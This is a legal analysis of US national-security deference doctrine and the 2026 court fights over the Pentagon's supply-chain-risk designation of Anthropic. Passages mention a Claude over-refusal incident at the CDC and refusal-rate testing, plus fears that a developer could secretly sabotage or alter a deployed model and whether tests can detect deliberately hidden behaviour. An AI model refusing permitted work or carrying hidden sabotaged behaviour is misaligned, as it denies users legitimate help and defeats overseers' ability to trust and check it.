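The government can also claim the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of a civil case. If the privilege covers evidence essential to the case, a judge may have to dismiss the case. The Supreme Court upheld the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), when widows of men killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. After the report became public decades later, the families said it contained no real secrets, but an appeals court refused to reopen the case.

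Secrecy has a practical justification in AI cases. The Amazon report on Fable 5's safeguards might have taught readers how to get past them. But a judge reading the government's evaluation alone would not hear Anthropic's main answer, that a much weaker model could do the same thing. Anthropic could give that answer because it had seen the report. Legion, as a customer, would have been arguing about a flaw it knew only from public accounts.

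Criminal defendants get more protection, because prosecutors cannot ask a jury to convict on evidence that the defendant has not seen. The judge may approve an unclassified substitute for classified evidence, but can dismiss the charge if no substitute would allow a fair defence. The head of the lab might therefore learn more about the case against her if she sent the report without a licence and was prosecuted than if she obeyed BIS and sued, though she would risk 20 years in prison.

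## How far courts defer on national security

A researcher whose claim reaches a judge may still lose because of deference, the practice of accepting an official's judgement instead of deciding the question afresh. How much a judge defers depends on the kind of judgement the official made.

Suppose OFAC had put the hypothetical team's Chinese developer on the SDN List and refused to let the team send its flaw report. The head of the lab could dispute four parts of that decision.

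| What the judge reviews | The question in the team's case | Usual deference |
|---|---|---|
| A finding of fact | Does the developer work for China's armed forces? | High, if the record contains reasonable evidence |
| A prediction of harm | Would the report help those forces? | High, especially if Congress made the prediction |
| A reading of a statute | Is the report exempt as informational material? | Low since 2024 |
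| A choice of remedy | If OFAC made a mistake, does the refusal stand while it reconsiders? | Often considerable |

Judges also usually give the government some room to choose how it responds to a threat, for example with a ban instead of a warning.

### Peaceful training for terrorist groups

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is the main precedent for restricting expert help on security grounds. The plaintiffs, led by a human rights group, wanted to assist two organisations that the State Department had listed as terrorist in 1997. The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) was fighting the Turkish state, and the Tamil Tigers wanted a separate state in Sri Lanka. The plans that mattered most, set out in Chesney's *The Supreme Court, Material Support, and the Lasting Impact* (2014), were to train PKK members to settle disputes through international law, teach them to petition bodies such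 as the United Nations, and campaign for the Kurds in Turkey.

Federal law made it a crime to give a listed group "material support", which included training, expert advice, personnel and services. A defendant had to know that the group was listed or engaged in terrorism, but did not have to intend any harm. The plaintiffs therefore sued before doing anything, and the case took twelve years to reach the Supreme Court.

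The challengers argued that the law was too vague, and the government's explanations supported their argument. According to Heins (2013), its lawyers said that teaching geography to a listed group would be legal because it was general knowledge, but that teaching the "political geography of terrorist organizations" would be a crime because it was a specific skill. The Ninth Circuit found several of the law's terms vague.

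The Supreme Court disagreed that the law was too vague. Chief Justice John Roberts considered only what the plaintiffs planned to do. Lessons in international law clearly counted as "training". The plaintiffs could also clearly campaign for the Kurds independently, because "service" meant work coordinated with the group and "personnel" meant people under its direction. He left harder cases to be decided if they arose. Justia's *Material Support of Terrorist Organizations* notes that the three dissenters agreed with him about vagueness.

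The government asked the Court to apply intermediate scrutiny to the free speech claim. The Court refused because whether the plaintiffs could speak to the PKK depended on whether they would be passing on specialised knowledge. Chesney calls the test the Court applied strict scrutiny, though Roberts wrote only of a "more demanding" standard.

The government won anyway because six justices accepted its prediction that even peaceful help would lead to violence. Roberts wrote that such help frees resources that "may be put to violent ends", in a passage quoted by the reference publisher EBSCO. It also gives the group legitimacy, which helps it recruit and raise money. The PKK might open negotiations just to gain time to recover, or use what it learned about international bodies to disrupt them. If the petitions asked for money, the link to violence would be direct.

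Congress had declared that listed groups were so tainted by crime that any contribution to them furthered their crimes, and the executive agreed. Roberts thought judges should defer to that view because they know less about terrorism than the other branches do. Justia's summary says this deference applied even without an extensive record of concrete evidence. But Chesney points out that the majority also agreed with the view itself, so it is hard to tell how much the deference affected the result.

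Roberts ended by leaving open the possibility that some future uses of the law against speech might be invalid. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Upholds Law Banning Even Peaceful Support for Terrorist Groups* quotes him as saying that the Court "in no way" suggested the government could restrict independent speech, even speech that benefits a terrorist group. He also did not suggest that Congress could extend the ban to help for domestic organisations.

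Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, objected that the majority had failed to insist on "specific evidence, rather than general assertion", according to PBS NewsHour's *Supreme Court Says Anti-Terror Support Law Constitutional*. He doubted that lessons in peaceful advocacy free up anything a group could spend on weapons. He also thought the legitimacy argument had no natural limit, since almost any speech in a group's favour adds to its standing. He would have limited convictions to people who knew or intended that their help would further terrorism.

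### Whether *Holder* would cover a flaw report

A safety researcher who publishes a flaw is speaking independently, so *Holder* gives the government little support for stopping her. Reporting the flaw privately to a listed developer is closer to what the plaintiffs in that case planned, because she chooses the recipient and gives it useful information.

The argument that free help releases resources for other uses is stronger here than it was in *Holder*. The PKK would probably not have paid for lessons in UN procedure, so free lessons saved it little. An AI company pays engineers to find flaws, and if outsiders do some of that work for free, it can move those engineers to a military contract. One report saves the company very little, though, so the argument is stronger against a long programme of free testing.

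The legitimacy argument is weaker, at least for a company on the Entity List. Heins quotes a Justice Department lawyer who told the Ninth Circuit that Congress wanted terrorist groups to be "radioactive". BIS does not treat Zhipu that way. Americans may buy from the company and use its models, and US government evaluators have tested one, so officials can hardly argue that a flaw report gives Zhipu legitimacy the government is trying to deny it. They could argue this about a developer on the SDN List, which is meant to isolate those on it.

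The government would also lack the finding by Congress that helped it in *Holder*. BIS has said that Zhipu advances China's military modernisation, which is some evidence, but Congress has not found that every contribution to the company does the same. Judge Furman relied on a similar gap when he ruled for the Americans who help the International Criminal Court.

The Supreme Court's definition of "service" might help the researcher too. If she sends a report that nobody asked for, she has not coordinated with the developer. She would be coordinating with it if she answered its questions or joined a call with its engineers. But Roberts was interpreting the terrorism statute, and OFAC could argue that "service" has a wider meaning in a sanctions order.

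A judge who followed *Holder* would probably let the government stop an American from spending months working with a military-linked laboratory on its safeguards. A ban on sending the laboratory a single description of a flaw would be harder to defend, particularly if the same flaw endangers Americans who use the laboratory's open-weight model.

### Predictions about TikTok

In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance, the Chinese-controlled owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business or lose access to the US market. The US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), a week after hearing the case.

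The Court relied on the risk to personal data. TikTok collected information on 170 million American users, in some cases including their contact lists, and Chinese law lets the government demand data from companies. TikTok did not seriously dispute any of this, but argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to spy.

That dispute was about a prediction, and the justices said they owed "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress". They accepted that China might not yet have used TikTok in this way, but found it enough that Congress had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, including China's long effort to build up data on Americans. Quoting *Holder*, they gave the government's "informed judgment" substantial respect.

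The Court was nearly as lenient about the remedy. TikTok proposed milder measures, such as warnings to users and limits on sharing data, but these did not change the outcome because intermediate scrutiny does not require the government to pick the mildest measure that would work. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote separately, found the record persuasive partly because officials had spent years negotiating with TikTok over alternatives.

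The ruling was narrower than the result suggests. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to a law about who controls a company, though Justice Sotomayor thought it plainly did. The Court did not rely on the classified evidence, and it said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

The government had also argued that China could secretly change what Americans saw on TikTok. The Court did not decide whether this justification was content-based, because it concluded that Congress would have passed the law over concerns about data collection alone. Justice Gorsuch welcomed the Court's choice not to endorse the argument, writing that "covert content manipulation" could also be called "editorial discretion".

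That omission matters for Chinese AI models. The data argument would support limits on using a Chinese developer's website, but not a ban on running downloaded weights on a university's machines. If the government justified such a ban by saying the model slants its answers in China's favour, it would be relying on the argument the Court avoided. A ban based on the fear that the model writes insecure code would be easier to defend, because that fear has nothing to do with opinions.

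Who made the prediction also matters. The House passed the TikTok bill by 352 votes to 65 and the Senate by 79 to 18, after years of investigation. Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models by letter, without interagency review. The government could cite *Holder* to ask a court to respect his judgement too, but the judge would have much less reason to assume that anyone had tested it.

### Listed companies and the evidence against them

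Most of the recent rulings on facts concern the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The government lost an early case, brought by the phone maker Xiaomi. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed Xiaomi under an older statute, a step that would have forced Americans to stop investing in it. The Pentagon cited Xiaomi's work on 5G and artificial intelligence, and a state award its founder, Lei Jun, had received for helping to build Chinese socialism.

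Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked Xiaomi's listing that March. He observed that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics, and that some 500 entrepreneurs had received the award. He also doubted that serious security interests were at stake, because the department had barely used its listing power for nearly two decades, then made a burst of listings at the end of Trump's first term. The government removed the company from the list in May.

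*Xiaomi v. Department of Defense* is useful to AI companies because it shows that working on a technology with military uses is not enough to justify a listing. It is less useful now that Congress has replaced the old list with one that has broader criteria. The Pentagon may list a company as a "military-civil fusion contributor" under the new criteria if, for instance, the company knowingly receives certain kinds of help from the Chinese state.

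Hesai and DJI challenged their listings under the new law, and both lost before Judge Paul Friedman in 2025. Hesai makes lidar, the laser sensors that help cars detect their surroundings, and DJI is the world's largest maker of civilian drones. Friedman interpreted the statute himself rather than simply accepting the government's reading. Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025) reports that he began by working out what "military-civil fusion contributor" meant. He deferred more to the government on the evidence. According to PetaPixel's *DJI Loses Its Lawsuit Against the Pentagon* (2025), he found enough to show that DJI might fit that category, which was sufficient to keep it on the list.

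Both companies appealed, and in August 2026 the D.C. Circuit reversed the Hesai ruling and part of the DJI ruling. Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, shows how little evidence a finding of fact needs. China's economic planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers". The Pentagon cited a news article saying that such centres enjoy subsidies and tax breaks, and inferred that DJI was receiving them. DJI objected that being eligible for a benefit is different from getting it. Garcia held that the inference was reasonable, and gave no weight to the statement by DJI's lawyers that the company had never received help through the scheme.

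DJI also complained that the Pentagon had not listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen or Nissan, which it said had the same status. The court replied that the department need not investigate every comparable company before it lists one. An AI developer that complained of unequal treatment would get the same answer, unless officials had already considered a rival and decided not to list it.

But the court would not accept a reason that officials had not given. In the public version of the Pentagon's report, everything under the heading "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base" was blacked out. Friedman had filled the gap with arguments from the government's lawyers and facts from elsewhere in the report. Under a rule from the 1940s, judges may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency relied on, and the hidden reasons might have been unrelated to the lawyers' arguments.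 The court told Friedman to reconsider the point, and left him to decide whether to read the classified version and whether DJI's lawyers may see any of it.

Four days later, Garcia (2026) ruled in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* that the Pentagon had denied Hesai a fair procedure. Because listing bars a company from certain federal contracts and grants and harms its reputation, the department had to show Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply before making a final decision. DJI had lost on this point because it argued only that the listing had shut it out of its trade, which was hard to maintain when it had most of the world market.

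The government answered that notice would give companies time to hide their links to Beijing, for example by moving assets into new firms. Garcia accepted that a specific danger of that kind could justify acting before giving notice, but a general appeal to national security was not enough, and the department had not explained how the danger applied to Hesai, a publicly traded company already on the list.

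The court became deferential again when it chose a remedy. It sent the case back to the Pentagon but left the listing in place, as it had done in earlier cases about terrorist groups. The Pentagon had relisted Hesai in June 2026 anyway. DJI also stayed on the list (McNabb, 2026, *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*).

Akin's *James Tysse Named Litigator of the Week by The American Lawyer* (2026) calls the Hesai decision a landmark. Akin represented Hesai, so its praise is expected, but the decision does give companies such as Alibaba a way to see and answer part of the case against them. Researchers who work with a listed company do not get this right, because the Pentagon has not listed the researchers themselves.

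### Who decides what a statute means

Courts now defer least on the meaning of statutes. Under *Chevron* (1984), judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law that it administered. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, and they must respect any discretion that Congress clearly gave it.

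*Van Loon v. Treasury*, decided by the Fifth Circuit that November, shows the change in a sanctions case. OFAC had blocked Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service, after North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued. IEEPA lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Some of Tornado Cash's programs ran on a public network, and nobody could alter them, remove them or stop others from using them. The court held that these programs are not property because nobody can own them. It accepted that the hacking was a real danger but said that Congress would have to update the law.

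If OFAC blocked a developer of open-weight models, a researcher could make this argument about copies of the weights already in circulation. It would be weaker than in the Tornado Cash case, because nobody controlled the Tornado Cash programs, whereas a developer usually holds whatever copyright exists in its weights and sets their licence terms. A very permissive licence would make the two cases more similar.

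*Loper Bright* could also weaken OFAC's narrow reading of the exemption for informational materials, under which the exemption protects only finished work. In 2011 the Third Circuit deferred to that reading under *Chevron* when it upheld the conviction of Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer who had supplied a chemical-industry database to Iranian companies. A court today would have to decide for itself whether a ban on helping to write a paper "indirectly" regulates the paper. But the Supreme Court said that older rulings based on *Chevron* remain good law, so the 2011 decision may still bind a researcher in Pennsylvania, though it does not bind one in California.

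The Supreme Court applied its own reading of IEEPA on 20 February 2026, when it struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs. It held that the statute does not authorise tariffs at all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling* reports the government's argument that the case was about presidential power in foreign affairs and emergencies, which did not persuade six of the justices. As Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains, the Court reasoned mainly that a power to "regulate" imports does not necessarily include the power to tax them, which belongs to Congress. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito.

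The ruling is little help to someone challenging an ordinary sanctions ban, because IEEPA expressly lets the president block property and prohibit transactions. It helps most when officials stretch a word in the statute to cover something new. A researcher could then cite it to show that declaring an emergency does not change what the statute's words mean.

Neither decision helps a researcher as much in a dispute with BIS. *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, which mostly does not apply to export controls, so a researcher who sues over a licence would still have to meet the strict test in *Changji*. She would be in a stronger position as a defendant in a prosecution, because a court must interpret the law before it can convict her.

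BIS's regulations, not the statute, define many of the terms that matter to testers, such as "release" and "technology". Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), judges may still accept an agency's reasonable reading of its own unclear regulation, but not a new reading that takes people by surprise. If BIS decided that chatting with a hosted model was a release, its three opinions on cloud software would be good evidence that this reading was a surprise.

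### Why judges defer, and what can go wrong

One argument for deference is that officials may have information that judges lack. Intelligence agencies may know that a laboratory shares its work with an army but be unable to say so without exposing their source. A judge who hears one such case a year also has little to compare it with. These cases often require predictions as well. Justice Gorsuch quoted an older opinion in which the Court said that such judgements involve "large elements of prophecy", and there is no reason to think that judges predict better than officials.

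Speed is another reason for courts to defer. If a model can help someone attack a hospital tonight, a hearing in three weeks would be too late. Accountability is also a reason, because voters can remove a president who misjudges a threat but cannot remove a federal judge. The accountability argument is much stronger for the TikTok law, which every member of Congress could vote on publicly, than for an unpublished letter to one company.

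Critics reply that officials sometimes cite security when they have another reason. Contreras suspected something similar in Xiaomi's case, and the courts that reviewed the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in 2026 had to decide how far to trust the Pentagon's stated reasons. A judge who defers on everything cannot catch a pretext, because an official can always claim a security motive.

The other difficulty is that nobody may ever find out whether a prediction was wrong. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast because it trusted the army's assessment of the danger. Four decades later a federal judge set aside Fred Korematsu's conviction for staying in his home area, after researchers found that the government had withheld reports contradicting the army. In the less extreme case of TikTok, the Court accepted that the danger justified a ban,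 but President Trump then repeatedly suspended the law, and the app kept running until a deal gave American investors a majority of its US business. The public still does not know whether China used the data. The suspensions weaken the claim that judges had no time to look more closely, though they do not prove that Congress was wrong, because a president may accept a real risk for other reasons.

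AI safety claims are easier to test than most predictions about foreign governments. Experiments can partly answer whether a jailbreak gives people abilities they could not get elsewhere, and Anthropic tried to find out by giving the same tasks to weaker models. A judge could appoint an expert with security clearance to repeat such a comparison in private. She could then defer to officials on whether a foreign army would want the result, which they know more about, without also having to take their word for what the model can do.

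## The Anthropic designation and the two courts that judged it

In March 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Two federal courts then had to decide how far to trust officials' predictions about an AI model. A judge in California ruled against the Pentagon in August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for it in September.

### The contract dispute

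US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system chooses and attacks a target without a human decision.

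In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

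On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company, and that no business working with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed formal determinations on 3 March.

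### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national-security systems. Congress passed it in 2010 out of fear that foreign suppliers might hide malicious code in military technology. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and lets an agency head bar both contracts with a supplier and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work.

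The 2018 Act requires challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days and bars every other court from hearing them. The older statute has no such rule, so Anthropic could challenge the designation under that statute, along with the two posts, in an ordinary trial court. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

| Government action | What it prohibited | Position in November 2026 |
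|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | All use of Anthropic's products by federal agencies | Lin has blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's post | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | Lin has blocked it |
| Designation under section 3252 | Anthropic's products in national-security systems, supplied directly or through a contractor | Lin has set it aside |
| Designation under section 4713 | Anthropic's products in work for the Pentagon | In force |

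Hegseth's post went much further than either statute allowed. Read literally, it barred an aircraft maker with one military contract from using Claude to design a civil airliner. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this. The designation still in force only requires the aircraft maker to keep Claude out of its work for the Pentagon. That can still be hard, because a contractor may not know which of its software suppliers use Claude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises contractors to look for these indirect uses before they certify that they comply.

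### What Lin found in the record

The government's entire explanation for the section 3252 designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The memo is dated 2 March, the first working day after the posts, which suggested to Lin that officials had written the reasons to fit a decision Hegseth had already made.

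Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic responded with sworn statements that it cannot access a model, change it, shut it down or read the prompts once the Pentagon has installed it. The government offered no contrary evidence and dropped the claim. It also accepted that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

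The government then relied on the risk that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version of its model. Lin replied that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model, and that the Pentagon decides when to install it. She had no evidence that those tests would miss sabotage. A different record could have made her decision harder, because safety researchers are still studying whether tests can reveal behaviour a developer has deliberately hidden.

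Michael also complained in his memo that Anthropic's leaders had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. He later explained that an executive had raised the matter with a software contractor. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. In court, government lawyers also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

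The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its own regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael held a different post. The statute required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. In six identical letters, he said none was available, without discussing any. One obvious milder measure was to stop buying Claude, which Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon do.

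Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the statute, which covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. She read those words as aimed at covert acts, whereas a supplier that openly insists on a contract term has told its customer what it will not do.

### Retaliation and national security

To win its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had not spoken.

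Lin found the motive in the officials' statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael wrote that the risk grew as the company began behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two contested restrictions had been in place for about two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

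The government reasonably answered that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that officials acted only when it refused a contract term they considered essential. Timing alone cannot show why officials acted, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism. Michael's memo is better evidence for Anthropic, since a company's attitude to the press has little bearing on whether its software is safe. Government lawyers also said they feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this to mean that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had accepted the terms.

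She accepted that courts should defer to officials on national security, but quoted the Supreme Court's warning in *Holder* that such concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". The officials had not behaved as though they feared a saboteur. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April the White House was discussing how to work with the company on its Mythos model. Trump's order also covered agencies with no national security role, which the fear of sabotage could not explain.

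At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not say yes or no.

Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before acting. She relied on the D.C. Circuit's ruling for the lidar maker Hesai nine days earlier, and pointed out that Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to installed models. She rejected the separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means.

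Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, defended the Pentagon the next day in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He agreed that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security", but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to forbid an aircraft maker to use Claude on an airliner.

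### The D.C. Circuit's answer

The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the designation under section 4713. In April it had refused to suspend that designation while the case continued. The judges were reluctant to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they weighed this concern against what they described as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

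Judge Gregory Katsas, who also wrote the *Changji* opinion on export controls, wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Section 4713 applies when "any person" might sabotage a product, maliciously add a function to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, so as to disrupt or manipulate how it works. Anthropic argued that "sabotage" and "maliciously" showed that Congress meant only hostile acts. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority replied that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive. On that reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating its design and operation, whatever its reasons.

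The majority then found "ample support" for Hegseth's conclusion. Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had stopped the model from doing tasks government users requested. The question about the military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's fear that "a critical defense system" might "fail to engage" because Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contract through training.

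Lin considered largely the same facts, but she gave weight to how each incident ended, while the majority gave weight to its having happened at all. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that in Washington the government had also abandoned its claim about installed models. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could influence it through later versions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the oral argument in May. That is a fair description of a large model, but it applies equally to the competing models the Pentagon planned to use instead.

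On free speech, Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. A customer can normally stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes, even if the supplier has explained those terms publicly.

The 2018 Act usually requires notice before a designation, but an agency head may delay it after finding that an urgent national-security interest requires immediate action. Hegseth had made that finding. Katsas held that the Pentagon met the constitutional requirement by promptly giving its reasons and then letting Anthropic contest them. The Pentagon reconsidered and confirmed the designation on 3 June, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026).

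This is hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, in which another panel of the same court said that a general appeal to national security could not excuse a lack of notice. One difference is that Congress expressly allowed for emergencies in the 2018 Act. But the claim of urgency looks weak, since the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and expected Anthropic to keep supplying it in the meantime.

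Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Her objection has force because every software maker decides what its product will and won't do. If that counts as manipulation, the definition covers almost all of them. The only remaining limits are that the official who wants the exclusion must find that it is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But besides the disputed contract, the majority relied on restrictions built into the model, earlier refusals and doubts about a live operation, so a later court could limit the ruling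 to suppliers with a similar history.

### How both rulings can stand

The key difference between the two statutes is how they define the risk. Section 3252 requires a risk that "an adversary" might "subvert" a system, while section 4713 requires only a risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product. An American company that openly trains its model to refuse some orders can fall outside the first definition but within the second. Katsas distinguished the statutes on this ground, so he did not have to say that Lin had misread hers.

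The courts also reviewed different actions. Much of Lin's reasoning about retaliation concerned the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, neither of which was before the D.C. Circuit. A judge could find, without contradiction, that those measures punished speech but that a narrower exclusion from Pentagon work did not.

The different definitions of supply-chain risk do not fully explain the conflict, because the two judges also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Lin also held that the section 3252 designation was retaliatory, and Hegseth made it on the same day, after the same quarrel, as the one that Katsas upheld. Neither court has authority over the other, so both rulings stand unless a higher court or the full D.C. Circuit steps in.

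The Washington ruling matters more to a defence contractor, because one valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of Pentagon work. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies and its commercial business with companies that also serve the military.

### Rehearing and appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic argued the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the petition also attacks the majority's view that missing procedural steps were harmless because an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. Lin had refused to assume this about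 the designation she reviewed, reasoning that Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information.

Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request for a rehearing. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and the court had not announced a decision by then.

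In the California case, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in April, and the Ninth Circuit paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. National Law Review reported in October that nothing had happened in the case since Lin's permanent injunction. Neither side is known to have asked the Supreme Court to intervene.

### Safeguards as a supply risk

The D.C. Circuit opinion describes the kind of safeguards that red-teamers test. Anthropic blocks Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and trains it to follow a written set of principles. The majority treated Anthropic's ability to train restrictions into a model, which developers need to make models safer, as part of the security risk. It did not say that every such safeguard is a risk.

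A company that wants Pentagon contracts therefore has a reason to make its restrictions easy to remove. It could offer the government a separate version, as Anthropic already had with Claude Gov, without weakening its public models. No developer is publicly known to have weakened a public model's safeguards because of the ruling. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) says the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain. CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but National Law Review also says the Act could now reach other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants.

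The ruling might also change how people use test results. Researchers often measure how often a model refuses legitimate requests so that its developer can fix the problem. An official could now cite a high refusal rate as evidence that the supplier is unreliable. A supplier could also cite a low rate in its defense, and a company accused of hiding something in its model would benefit from independent tests. There is no sign that the Pentagon relied on outside research against Anthropic.

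### Warnings of silence among researchers

Fifteen groups filed friend-of-the-court briefs for Anthropic in Washington, and another filed one for the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity, and 149 former judges. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how AI could cause a catastrophe. Lin quoted them in her ruling.

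The brief's signers know their field, and self-interest does not easily explain their support, since some of them work for companies that stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. But they predicted that people would stop speaking out, and their signatures on a public brief show that they had not yet stopped themselves. They were also company employees, whereas an independent tester has no Pentagon contract to lose, though she may depend on a developer that has one.

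Lin's ruling does not show that any researcher dropped a paper or left out a result. She did not need to find that, because the legal test is whether the government's conduct would deter a person of ordinary firmness, and the government did not dispute that it would.

The government pointed out that Anthropic itself kept speaking, and Lin answered that her preliminary injunction had protected the company since March. The injunction is only part of the explanation, because the other designation stayed in force throughout. Anthropic can also afford to fight two lawsuits at once. A small developer that watched the dispute might have accepted the Pentagon's terms without anyone outside the negotiations knowing.

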